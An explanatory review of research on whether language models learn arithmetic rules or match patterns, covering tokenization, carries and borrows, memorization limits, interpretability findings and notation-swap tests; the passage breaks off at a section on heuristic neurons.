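# Testing whether language models extend arithmetic to subtraction, negative numbers and multiplication: what the tests can and cannot reveal

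## What an arithmetic test asks of a language model

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Given "34 + 53 =", a competent model continues with 87. The answer may come from a rule for addition that works on any two numbers, or from patterns that work on small, familiar numbers and fail elsewhere. One correct answer fits both explanations, so it is unclear whether the model can also solve 34 − 53, which has a negative answer, 34 × 53, or a sum of two forty-digit numbers. Researchers test this by giving models sets of problems and scoring their answers.

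By late 2026, the leading models do research mathematics and answer most long arithmetic problems correctly. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) reports that the strongest of ten models solved 217 of 220 sums and products, with sums of up to 1,000 digits. The open question is what these successes and the few remaining errors show about how the models get their answers.

### Tokens

A model reads and writes text in units called tokens, and a number may be one token or several. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models give every digit its own token, while newer versions of Meta's Llama have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits. A model produces each token in one complete pass through the network, so tokenization affects how many digits it must produce at once. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output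 Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) illustrates this with the sum 347 + 231 = 578. Llama 3 has to produce 578 in a single pass, while Qwen 2 produces 5, then 7, then 8, and can use the earlier digits in each later pass.

To test how much the splitting of numbers into tokens matters, Baeumel and colleagues trained small models on three-digit addition, with the answer's units digit first. The best models that read and wrote each digit as a separate token got every test sum right, while the best that read and wrote whole numbers as single tokens averaged 85%. The researchers attribute the gap to the tokens of the answer, not those of the question. Their figures only partly support this, because models that read digits and wrote whole numbers trained about as erratically as those that used whole numbers for both, but the best of them reached 98.9%. The team's survey of 120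 recent papers on numerical reasoning is harder to dispute. Only about a tenth of the papers report how the models split numbers, and 69% compare models that split them differently without mentioning the difference.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split numbers longer than three digits into chunks of three, starting from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208, 0. Adding 3529456 (352, 945, 6) gives 11831536 (118, 315, 36), whose chunks don't line up with the columns of the numbers being added. Writing the numbers with commas puts the splits in the usual places, as in 8,302,080. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) found that commas alone raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers from 75.6% to 97.8%. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well, so the gain probably didn't come from the model being more used to commas. Without separators, most of the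 errors were on sums whose answer had more digits than either number being added, and the model got only 8.25% of those right. Much of its failure at addition therefore came from the way the numbers were split.

### Addition, and writing from the wrong end

The school procedure for addition works from right to left, one column at a time. For 47 + 38, 7 + 8 makes 15, so one writes 5 and carries 1; then 4 + 3 + 1 makes 8, and the answer is 85. In general, if a column contains the digits a and b and the carry into it is c, which is either 0 or 1, the answer digit is the last digit of a + b + c. The carry out is 1 if a + b + c is at least 10, and 0 otherwise. The same step works for every column, so a model that had learned it and could repeat it reliably could add forty-digit numbers.

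A carry can travel across several columns, because a column whose digits add up to 9 passes on any carry it receives. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) therefore measures a carry chain by the longest run of such columns. Changing the last digit of 444 in 555 + 444 = 999 can give 555 + 448 = 1003, a sum from *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024). That one change alters every digit of the answer and adds a new one at the front.

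This causes no difficulty on paper, because people start with the units and have each carry before they need it. A language model normally writes the leading digit first, so it must write the 1 of 1003 before it has written anything about the units. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) prove that a procedure that writes the leading digit first needs access to every digit of both numbers from the start, whereas one that writes the units first needs only two digits and a carry at each step. They then trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on three-digit sums. It reached about 87% accuracy with answers in the usual order and nearly 100% with the answers reversed.

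A model can usually get the first digit of a sum right by looking just one column ahead. In 147 + 255 = 402, the next column contains 4 + 5 = 9, so whether it sends a carry depends on the units. Any other column total would have settled the matter. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, count 19 possible totals, of which 18 settle the carry and one leaves a 50% chance of guessing it, and conclude that this shortcut gets the first digit right about 97% of the time. Their count treats all 19 totals as equally likely, but two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, which lowers the figure to 95%. Either way, a test made of random three-digit sums barely penalizes a model that ignores long carries.

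### Subtraction

Subtraction also works column by column, with borrows in place of carries. In 367 − 128, 7 is smaller than 8, so the ones column borrows ten from the tens column, giving 17 − 8 = 9. The remaining columns give 6 − 1 − 2 = 3 and 3 − 1 = 2, so the answer is 239. A column with two equal digits passes an incoming borrow to the next column, just as a column totalling 9 passes on a carry in addition.

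In subtraction, unlike addition, the order of the operands matters. 34 + 53 and 53 + 34 are equal, but 34 − 53 is −19 and 53 − 34 is 19. A model that always subtracted the smaller number from the larger would get every problem with a positive answer right and every problem with a negative answer wrong.

The other demand is the sign. It stands in front of the first digit, so a model that answers directly has to settle it before writing any digit at all. That takes a comparison of the two numbers, and the deciding column may be the last, as in 325 − 329. The sign also governs all the digits that follow. Working through 325 − 329 in columns as if the answer were positive gives 996 with a borrow left over, which looks nothing like the true magnitude, 4. (Magnitude here means the size of a number without its sign.)

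Someone subtracting on paper can work out the sign of the answer last. In Mohsenvand's version of the procedure, if a borrow is left over, they swap the operands and record a minus sign. Lee and colleagues trained models on two written procedures for cases such as 128 − 367. The first compares the numbers and then works out −(367 − 128). The second subtracts column by column, lets the leading column go negative, and then combines the results to get −300 + 61 = −239. Models did considerably worse with the first procedure, and most of their errors came from picking the wrong number as the larger. Comparing numbers is a separate skill, and practising addition gives a model no obvious reason to learn it.

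### Multiplication

Multi-digit multiplication includes ordinary addition, because its last step is to add the partial products. For 34 × 53, the partial products are 34 × 3 = 102 and 34 × 5 = 170, with the 170 shifted one place to the left to make 1,700. Adding 102 and 1,700 gives 1,802.

As numbers get longer, the work of multiplying them grows much faster than the work of adding them. Adding two forty-digit numbers takes forty column sums, while multiplying them takes 1,600 single-digit products and then the addition of forty rows. Carries within a row can be as large as 8. The middle of the answer is the hardest part, because up to forty of the single-digit products contribute to one column there. A model that writes no intermediate steps has to do all of this within the forward passes that produce the answer.

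### How many problems there are

A model could have stored the answers for small numbers, since the whole numbers from 0 to 999 form only a million ordered pairs. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports that subtraction gives a positive answer for 499,500 of these pairs, a negative answer for 499,500 and zero for the remaining 1,000. Numbers of up to ten digits form 10²⁰ pairs, which is too many to store.

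Turning this into a limit requires an estimate of how much a model can memorize. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, and found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter (an adjustable number inside the network). *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work. The rough requirements below assume 3.6 bits per parameter and count the bits needed to pick out one answer among all possible sums.

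| Size of the numbers | Ordered pairs | Bits per answer | Parameters needed to store every sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 3 digits | 10⁶ | 11 | 3 million |
| up to 5 digits | 10¹⁰ | 18 | 50 billion |
| up to 10 digits | 10²⁰ | 34 | 10²¹ |

A model with 8 billion parameters could hold the whole table of three-digit sums in less than a thousandth of its memory, but the ten-digit table would need more than a hundred billion such models. Training could not have supplied the ten-digit table either. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even if each token had been a complete ten-digit sum, the training text would have included fewer than one in six million of the possible sums. Five digits is the borderline case. A large model has room for that table, but could have learned it only if its training text included nearly all ten billion sums. The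 small models of Quirke and colleagues, with about 10 million parameters, have too little memory for it by a factor of 5,000, so their near-perfect scores on five-digit sums cannot come from a stored table.

This argument rules out only the possibility that the model stores each sum separately. The column rule is far more compact than a table of sums, but so is a collection of heuristics, which are shortcuts that give the right answer for only some inputs. The count is still useful for testing commercial models, because outsiders cannot inspect their training data. Researchers who train their own models can use held-out problems, which they keep out of the training set. Everyone else has to use numbers so long that the problem was almost certainly not in the training data.

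### The conditions of a test

The same model can do well or badly on arithmetic depending on how researchers run the test. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to answer requests. A zero-shot prompt contains just the question, and a few-shot prompt shows some solved examples first. Even the wording of the prompt can change the score. In *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gave an early Llama model with 65 billion parameters the same 401 problems under several prompts. The model scored 28% when the prompt opened with the code for a typeset equation and under 5% when the prompt opened with "Calculate:".

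Written working, or chain of thought, is the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. It turns one hard step into many easier ones, and testers can easily allow it by accident. Jobanputra and colleagues let base models write up to 20 tokens and instruction-tuned models up to 500, so a difference between the two groups may reflect the extra training, the extra tokens, or both. A model can also run out of tokens before it finishes. Mohsenvand allowed each reasoning model 32,768 tokens and scored an unfinished reply as wrong. Qwen3.5-27B missed 99 problems, and on 93 of them it had used up its tokens, so those 93 failures are weak evidence about whether its arithmetic was sound.

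If the model may use a calculator or run code, the result is exact, but the computation happens outside the network. The test then measures whether the model gave the tool the right problem. The arithmetic results in the following sections come from models working without such tools.

Exact-match scoring counts an answer as right only if the sign and every digit are right. Asked for 71786 × 21638, ChatGPT gave Yuan and colleagues 1,551,402,068. The correct product is 1,553,305,468. The answer is off by about an eighth of one percent, and its first three and last two digits are correct, but under exact match it is simply wrong. The measure is also stricter for longer answers. *The Confidence Shortcut* applies it to sums with 33 answer digits; a model that got each digit right 99% of the time, independently, would score only 72%. A lower score on longer numbers can therefore mean that a rule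 has stopped working, or only that there were more digits to get wrong.

Researchers who agree on all these conditions still disagree about what the scores mean. Some think models learn the rules of arithmetic and that their errors are mostly failures to carry those rules out. Others think models match patterns, which can work for many problems without amounting to a rule. A third view is that no finite test can identify a rule, because any list of correct sums also fits some other rule that differs from addition on sums outside the list. Philosophers discuss this puzzle using the names "plus" for addition and "quus" for the other rule.

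## The view that models learn the rules of arithmetic

The first view is that training can give a network a rule for addition, meaning one general procedure that gives the right answer for every pair of numbers in some range, including pairs that never appeared in training. This need not be the method taught in school, of adding column by column and carrying. The argument over whether language models have such rules took shape in 2020, when OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters.

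### GPT-3 and the dispute over its sums

OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 ten tests of 2,000 random problems each, worded as questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?" Four tests covered addition and four covered subtraction, with numbers of up to two, three, four or five digits. Another covered two-digit multiplication, and the last combined three single digits, as in 6 + (4 × 8). With 50 solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 had these exact-match scores:

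| Operation | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100% | 80.2% | 25–26% | 9–10% |
| Subtraction | 98.9% | 94.2% | 25–26% | 9–10% |
| Multiplication | 29.2% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The larger model scored 21.3% on the combined problems. A smaller version with 13 billion parameters solved only half of the two-digit addition and subtraction problems, and under a tenth of the others.

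The subtraction problems allowed negative answers. The researchers drew both numbers at random without putting the larger one first, and one of their examples is 34 minus 53. About half of the problems must therefore have had a negative answer. Even if all of GPT-3's errors on two-digit subtraction were on those problems, it still got about 98% of them right. The same calculation for three digits gives 88%. With 50 examples to follow, GPT-3 handled the sign well on short numbers, though some later base models omit the minus sign.

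The researchers gave two reasons for thinking that GPT-3 was calculating. First, GPT-3 was large enough to store every three-digit sum, but it could have memorized only those in its training text. When the researchers searched that text for their three-digit problems, they found just 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Second, GPT-3's wrong answers often lacked a carried 1, which looked like a slip in a calculation.

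Both reasons met objections on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion under nostalgebraist's critical post *GPT-3* (2020). The search had covered only two spellings, one with a plus sign and an equals sign and the other with the word "plus". It would have missed a sentence about a 350-calorie breakfast with 200 calories from one food and 150 from another, which also gives a model the sum 200 + 150. This is a fair point, but for stored answers to account for the three-digit score, other wordings would have had to supply over ninety times as many sums as the two spellings did. For four digits, where there are a hundred million pairs, the training text would have needed about 25 million different sums.

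The objection to the second reason was that a model might have memorized the single-digit sums and applied them column by column. Such a model would drop carries too, without having any rule for them, but it would score lower than GPT-3 did. Of the 100 pairs of digits, 45 add up to 10 or more, so a model that never carried could get at most 55% of two-digit sums right and about 30% of three-digit sums. GPT-3 got 100% and 80%, so it must have carried most of the time. One commenter asked whether it ever carried a 1 when it shouldn't have. Needless carries would suggest that the model was guessing when to carry, but OpenAI's researchers didn't report how often each kind of error occurred.

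nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, was more puzzled by the 50 examples. If GPT-3 had learned ordinary arithmetic from its training text, it should hardly need them, because the plus sign already has its usual meaning. Yet four-digit addition rose from 4% with no examples to 14% with one and 25.5% with 50. What could the fiftieth example convey that the first 49 had not? One explanation is that the examples only signal that the task is arithmetic, but one or two should be enough for that. The other is that GPT-3 had a general ability to pick up any formal system from examples, with arithmetic as one case. nostalgebraist thought this would be remarkable in a language model, and doubted it.

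To test for the general ability, nostalgebraist proposed "fake arithmetics", in which the symbols have invented meanings. A model with this ability should do about as well on these as on real arithmetic, and its score should depend more on how complicated the invented system is than on how closely it resembles the real one. Another commenter suggested giving the model a made-up operation, "@", with a few solved cases in the prompt. This is a good test of the general ability but a poor test of whether the model has a rule for addition, because such a rule is no help with "@" and a model could have one without the other.

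One commenter on nostalgebraist's post did not share these doubts, arguing that transformers are not naturally suited to arithmetic, so for the skill to appear at all was strong evidence of generalization. It is evidence of something beyond recall, but it doesn't identify the procedure the model uses. Researchers had to look inside networks to find that, and they started with very small ones.

### A rule that looks nothing like the school one

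In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 0 follows 112 and 100 + 50 gives 37. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers in training and eventually solved nearly all the others. It was small enough for the team to work out how it did so.

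The network adds by rotation. On an ordinary clock, 9 stands at 270° and 5 at 150°. Turning through both angles gives 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, so the hand points to 2. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and the cosine and sine of the combined angle follow from two identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

With x = 270° and y = 150°, the first gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, or 2 o'clock, so multiplying and adding the sines and cosines of two angles gives the sine and cosine of their sum, including the wrap-around.

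In the trained network, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, and the network uses five values of k at once: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each k amounts to a separate dial whose hand moves a different distance per hour. For every possible answer c, the network computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. A single dial would leave near ties. For 100 + 50, the correct answer, 37, scores 1 on the k = 14 dial, and the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. Adding the scores from all five dials with equal weight gives 5 for 37 and only 1.4 for 45.

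A formula that fits a network's behaviour may still not be what the network computes, so Nanda and colleagues used causal interventions, changing the network's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and checking the effect on its output. The network performed much worse when they removed any one of the five frequencies, and slightly better when they removed everything except those frequencies. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the main processing layer with formulas made of sines and cosines, and the accuracy stayed the same. Together, these results are very strong evidence that this network follows a rule.

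The network's test scores lagged behind what it had learned. In the first 1,400 passes through the training problems, it memorized them. It built the rotation procedure between passes 1,400 and 9,400 but still did badly on held-out problems during that time. Its score on those problems rose sharply only afterwards, as it lost the memorized answers. Someone testing it at pass 9,000 would have seen it fail, even though most of the rule was already in place.

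Researchers can also miss a rule by looking for it in the wrong form. Networks learn multiplication modulo a prime as well, but earlier analyses found no simple pattern of frequencies in them and took the method to be less orderly than the one for addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), those analyses used a mathematical tool suited to addition. With the equivalent tool for multiplication, the pattern is simple again: the network turns each number into an exponent and adds the exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. (Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which is also 5 modulo 7.)

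Networks don't all learn the same rule. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks trained with different settings learned different mechanisms for the same modular addition. This is compatible with the view that models learn the rules of arithmetic, since two different procedures can both be correct, but working out how one network adds doesn't show how another does.

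### Carries and borrows in small models

Modular addition with one token per number involves no columns of digits. Quirke and colleagues studied the harder case, in which a model reads and writes ordinary numbers digit by digit. The latest version of their work covers 46 small transformers, with 16 trained on addition, 7 on subtraction and 23 on both. On numbers of up to 13 digits, 29 of the models made fewer than ten errors in a million problems. Addition was easier to learn, with 13 of the 16 addition models reaching this accuracy but only 2 of the 7 subtraction models.

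An earlier one-layer model reached 99% accuracy but could pass a carry only to the next column. Given 555 + 446, it answered 901 instead of 1001. A dropped carry can therefore come from a real but incomplete procedure, which is roughly how OpenAI's researchers had interpreted GPT-3's mistakes.

The accurate models have to write the leading digit first, so they work out the carries by the time they reach the equals sign. They mark each column as sending a carry, sending none or, if its digits add up to 9, undecided. An undecided column takes the state of the column to its right. In 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens are both undecided, but the units add up to 13 and send a carry. Both undecided columns therefore send one too, and the model can begin its answer with the 1 of 1003.

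Subtraction works the same way with borrows, except that the undecided columns are those with two equal digits. In 325 − 329, the first two columns are undecided and the last needs a borrow, so the borrow runs all the way to the front and the answer is negative. Meanwhile, the model works out the column differences in both directions, top minus bottom and bottom minus top, and the sign determines which set it uses. Here it uses bottom minus top and writes −004. Having both sets removes the difficulty of having to choose the sign before any digit.

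Quirke and colleagues first derived this procedure from what they saw in the trained models and then tried to refute it. An automated search found the required parts in all 27 accurate models that do addition, alone or with subtraction. In four of these models, they also copied activations from one problem into another. When the two problems differed only in the deciding carry, only the affected digit changed. In a five-digit addition model, they kept 48 of the 152 components and replaced the output of the others with averages. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, whereas keeping 48 randomly chosen components preserved none of it. A harsher version of this test left 62%, so the list of parts is good but probably incomplete.

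The rule view's best evidence that addition and subtraction can share components comes from models trained on both operations. The researchers started some of these models from a finished addition model and then trained them mostly on subtraction. In one such model, 42 of the 48 inherited components were still used for addition, 40 were also used for subtractions with positive answers and 29 for those with negative answers. A component that had added two digits typically learned to subtract them in either order as well. Models that learned the two operations together from the start shared components in the same way. Accuracy fell when the researchers kept resetting the inherited parts to their original state, so the addition circuit was a useful starting point for subtraction but couldn't subtract until training had changed it.

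### How large language models represent numbers

Large models learned their arithmetic from ordinary text, and nobody has worked out their procedure as completely, but there is good evidence that they also use rotations. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) further trained GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on general text, on sums of two numbers up to 260. It got 99.74% of held-out sums right. For 15 + 93, some parts of the network raised the scores of all answers near 108, while others raised the scores of every even number or every number with the right last digit, and only 108 scored well on all of these criteria.

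The researchers checked this by filtering out one kind of signal at a time. Accuracy fell to 6% without the slow waves, which carry rough size, and to 27% without the fast waves, which carry remainders. Removing slow waves from the layers that mainly estimate size made answers wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but left the last digit right. Removing fast waves from the layers that mainly handle remainders produced errors of less than 6. The theory predicts both kinds of error, but there is no reason to expect them from a model that looks up stored sums.

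The fast waves come from training on general text. A copy of GPT-2-XL that Zhou and colleagues trained only on these sums never developed them. It scored 94.4%, with frequent off-by-one errors. A smaller GPT-2 trained the same way reached only 54%, but when the team gave it the pretrained model's number representations and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs. The pretrained model had evidently learned something about numbers from ordinary text that carried over to addition.

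Zhou and colleagues suspect the same mechanism in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the models' errors on these sums were always multiples of 10. This evidence is weaker, since a model using the column procedure would also be wrong by 10 or 100 if it dropped a carry.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models without any extra training on sums. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J scored 80.5%, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. They describe each number inside the models as a point on a helix, a curve like a spiral staircase. Height gives the number's size, and the angle gives its place in a repeating cycle, so 7, 17 and 27 lie directly above one another on a cycle of ten. Their full description has nine terms, two for each of the cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and one linear term for size.

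To see whether GPT-J uses this helix, they gave it one sum and replaced its activations for the first number with those from another sum. This raised the score of the other sum's answer by 8.3 points on the model's internal scale. Inserting only the nine-term helix raised it by 7.2, so the helix contains most of what the model needs for addition. A polynomial with as many terms raised it by only 3.1. For subtracting 23, the helix did nearly as well as the full activations, at 7.1 against 7.5. That test used only numbers from 23 upward, so no answer was negative. The helix did worse for multiplying by 1.5, at 5.2 against 7.9, so the model must also use something there that the helix leaves out.

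The cycles depend on how people write numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports an experiment in which models learned six-digit addition in different number bases. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from a model's activations, could recover remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and by 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16 they did no better than guessing. The paper's explanation is that 10 and 15 are each a product of smaller numbers that share no factor other than 1, while 16 is not. If that's right, a model's internal number system partly reflects the notation it was trained on, and a rule built on that system is specific to decimal numerals.

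A rule should also work outside its usual setting. Feucht, Lubana and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, describe a "general-purpose addition module" in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds as it would for plain numbers, 8 + 6 = 14, and converts the result to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could count around it. In the full paper, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), the team trained probes on addition problems alone and used them to change the number that the model was representing. The model's answers about months, weekdays and hours changed to match. This is the most direct evidence so far that a general language model uses one addition mechanism for different purposes, and it is difficult to explain if the model stores separate patterns for each kind of question.

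### The gap between the two kinds of evidence

The small models follow complete rules, but they were trained very differently from a general language model. Quirke and colleagues' models have a vocabulary of only 14 symbols and were trained on new problems at every step. The researchers also added more of the cases that early models got wrong. These made up about 60% of the problems and included long carries, negative answers and pairs of equal numbers, for which an early model had answered −000000. Ordinary text does not provide such training. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that their findings apply to the largest models, and they cite work suggesting that those models add by combining lookup tables with estimates of size.

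For large models the evidence is less complete and covers much smaller numbers. Zhou and colleagues, like Kantamneni and Tegmark, chose sums in which each number, including the answer, fits into one token, so the models never had to carry from one token to another. Even for these sums, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which GPT-J combines two helices into a third. They assume that it uses the trigonometric identities, but allow that rotation may be only one of several methods. Another team, studying similar models, concluded that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Kantamneni and Tegmark also note that a model such as Google's Gemma 2, which reads every digit as a separate token, must have some further procedure for putting the digits together.

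## The view that models match patterns

A model could also get sums right without a general procedure, by relying on features they share with sums in its training text. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) calls this "case-based reasoning". Such a model does more than store answers. It could learn, for example, that two numbers ending in 5 always have a sum ending in 0, and apply this to new numbers without learning to add. If models work this way, their accuracy should depend on how closely a problem resembles those in their training text.

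### Common and rare numbers

The products 24 × 18 and 23 × 18 are equally hard to work out by the school procedure: 192 + 240 = 432 and 184 + 230 = 414. GPT-J got the first right but gave 462 for the second. When each number was multiplied by the numbers from 0 to 99, the model's accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher for 24 than for 23. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) linked this difference to the model's training text, in which 24 appears more often than 23.

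GPT-J learned from the Pile, a public collection of English documents, so the researchers could count how often each whole number of up to six digits appeared in it. They then gave the model 10,000 multiplication problems and 10,000 addition problems, each with two numbers below 100. For each number, they averaged the model's accuracy over the problems containing it, and they compared the most common tenth of the numbers with the rarest tenth. In some versions, "#" replaced "plus" or "times", so the model had to work out the operation from the solved examples.

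| Task | Solved examples | Accuracy | Gap between common and rare numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 25.5% | 69.2 points |
| Multiplication | 16 | 25.4% | 64.1 points |
| Addition | 2 | 80.6% | 29.2 points |
| Addition | 16 | 83.9% | 17.9 points |
| Multiplication written "#" | 16 | 5.2% | 21.1 points |
| Addition written "#" | 16 | 15.1% | 17.2 points |

GPT-J's success at multiplication was therefore mostly success with a few common numbers. Memorized answers don't fully explain this, because accuracy still depended strongly on frequency after the researchers removed the problems whose operands and answer appeared together so often that the model had probably memorized them. The "#" results also bear on nostalgebraist's proposal to test models on invented arithmetics. GPT-J's accuracy fell from 84% to 15% when ordinary addition was given a new symbol, so it had little general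 ability to learn a formal system from examples.

Razeghi and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes the gap, and difficulty could also explain it. Small and round numbers dominate ordinary text, as *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, and they are also the easiest to multiply. A model with a real but unreliable procedure would do better on 10 × 47 than on 87 × 47 regardless of how often those numbers appeared in its training data. The comparison of 24 with 23 avoids this problem, but it covers only one pair of numbers.

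Even if frequency is the cause, the model might have a general procedure that works less well on numbers it has seldom read. Razeghi and colleagues gave two answers to this. The first was that a model that can't recognize numbers can't reason about them either. That may be a fair use of the word "reason", but it doesn't show whether the model has a general procedure. The second was that the model must have recognized even the rarest numbers in the test, because they appeared millions of times in the training text. But a model can recognize a number and still represent it imprecisely. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) attributes some of the models' arithmetic errors to departures from the usual wave-like pattern of number representations. Correcting the imprecise representations raised accuracy, as one would expect if the procedure was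 sound and its inputs were poor. This would be a strong reply to Razeghi and colleagues if the imprecisely represented numbers also turned out to be the rare ones.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count of operands for a model from 2025 or 2026. Recent papers that mention the effect, such as *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026), still cite the 2022 result. Two-digit problems would probably show little now, because the best models get nearly all of them right. The frequency of complete numbers can't explain success on sums of numbers hundreds of digits long, though the frequency of their tokens might still matter.

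The closest recent evidence comes from *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025), which found that small digits are more common than large ones in the training text of OLMo 2, an open model. The paper then tested six open models on problems whose correct answers contained all ten digits equally often, and the models wrote too many small digits. The digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits in Mistral-7B's answers, instead of 10%, and the skew was stronger in the first wrong digit of its wrong answers. The training text thus affects the errors a model makes, but these results don't show how it reaches its correct answers.

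### Sums in a different order or notation

Rules have consequences that one can test without knowing what a model was trained on. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, tested 12 then-leading models on sums of numbers up to 2⁶⁴, which has 20 digits. They reasoned that a model with a rule for addition should be equally good at A + B and B + A, should still add correctly when other symbols replace the digits, and should never do better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. The models scored between 73.8% and 99.8% with ordinary digits but failed all three tests.

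The change of symbols did the most damage. The letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c stood for the digits 0 to 9. The prompt didn't give this key, but it listed the sum of every pair of letters, explained how to carry and showed two solved problems. One of them was dcce + dae:

- In the last column, e + e = da, so one writes a and carries d.
- In the next, c + a + d = da, so one again writes a and carries d.
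- Then c + d + d = dd, so one writes d and carries d.
- Finally, d + d = a, and the answer is adaa.

In digits, this is 1996 + 126 = 2122. Nothing about the column procedure has changed, yet accuracy collapsed:

| Model | Digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 99.2% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
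| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.2% | 27.2% |

The paper's abstract reports accuracy of 7.5% or less with letters, but its full results contradict this. Exact-match scoring also exaggerates the drop in accuracy, since a model that got 90% of columns right would get only 12% of 20-digit sums right.

A bigger problem is that the test requires more than addition. The model has to learn an unfamiliar notation from the prompt and look up each step in a list of 55 sums. Strings of letters may also split into tokens that don't line up with the columns, the same problem that hurt GPT-3.5 on long numbers. The last two rows of the table suggest that these extra demands matter. The model in the last row, which DeepSeek made by training a Llama model on long written reasoning, was slightly worse than Llama 3.3 at ordinary addition but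 almost seven times as accurate with letters. Something other than skill at addition must account for much of that difference.

Models that certainly have a rule would also fail this test. Quirke and colleagues' small transformers, for example, can't process letters at all. If 3 and 7 traded meanings, the models would get most sums wrong, because their rule applies to the digits as they learned them. Failing with new symbols therefore shows that a model's skill depends on the notation, but not that the skill consists of separate patterns.

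When Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B further on sums written in digits, its accuracy on those sums rose from 83% to 97%, but its accuracy on sums written in letters fell to zero. When they trained it on letters instead, it reached 31% with letters and fell to zero with digits. The model is unlikely to have lost whatever ability to add it had, so the training probably taught it to treat every problem as if it were in the practised notation. If so, the failure of training on digits to help with letters isn't good evidence either that the model matches patterns instead of applying rules.

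*Semantic Deception* (2025) describes a test in which the prompt includes a dictionary from symbols to digits, and the model has to translate a sum of three- to five-digit numbers before adding. Scoring the translation and the addition separately would be more informative, because it would distinguish a model that translates badly but adds well from one that can't add.

A model can often fail the test of order just by making random errors. Qwen2.5-7B got A + B right and B + A wrong for 7,442 of 50,000 pairs. A model that is right 83% of the time and makes its errors at random would do this for 0.83 × 0.17 of the pairs, or about 7,050, so the count adds little to the error rate. A stricter count, of pairs that failed the test in all ten attempts, is better evidence. The small models averaged only about 50 such pairs, but Llama 3.3 70B had 1,771, or 3.5%, which is too many for random errors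 to produce. For those pairs, the order of the numbers affects the model's calculation, as it never would in the column procedure.

Many models did worse on numbers of four to six digits and then better on numbers of eight to ten. Yan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models use separate shortcuts for different lengths. In their detailed figures, however, Qwen2.5-7B's score falls from 95% at four digits to 79% at nine, then stays level up to thirteen. For models that do recover, the way numbers are split into tokens could explain the pattern, because a model that reads digits in threes handles some lengths more easily than others.

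They also found that explaining the column procedure in the prompt made models worse at arithmetic. This would be surprising if the models already used that procedure, but less so if they used another, such as rotation, and the prompt made them stop using it.

### Neurons that respond to patterns

The best evidence for pattern matching comes from studying the models' internals. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), the source of the phrase "bag of heuristics", studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without training them further on arithmetic.

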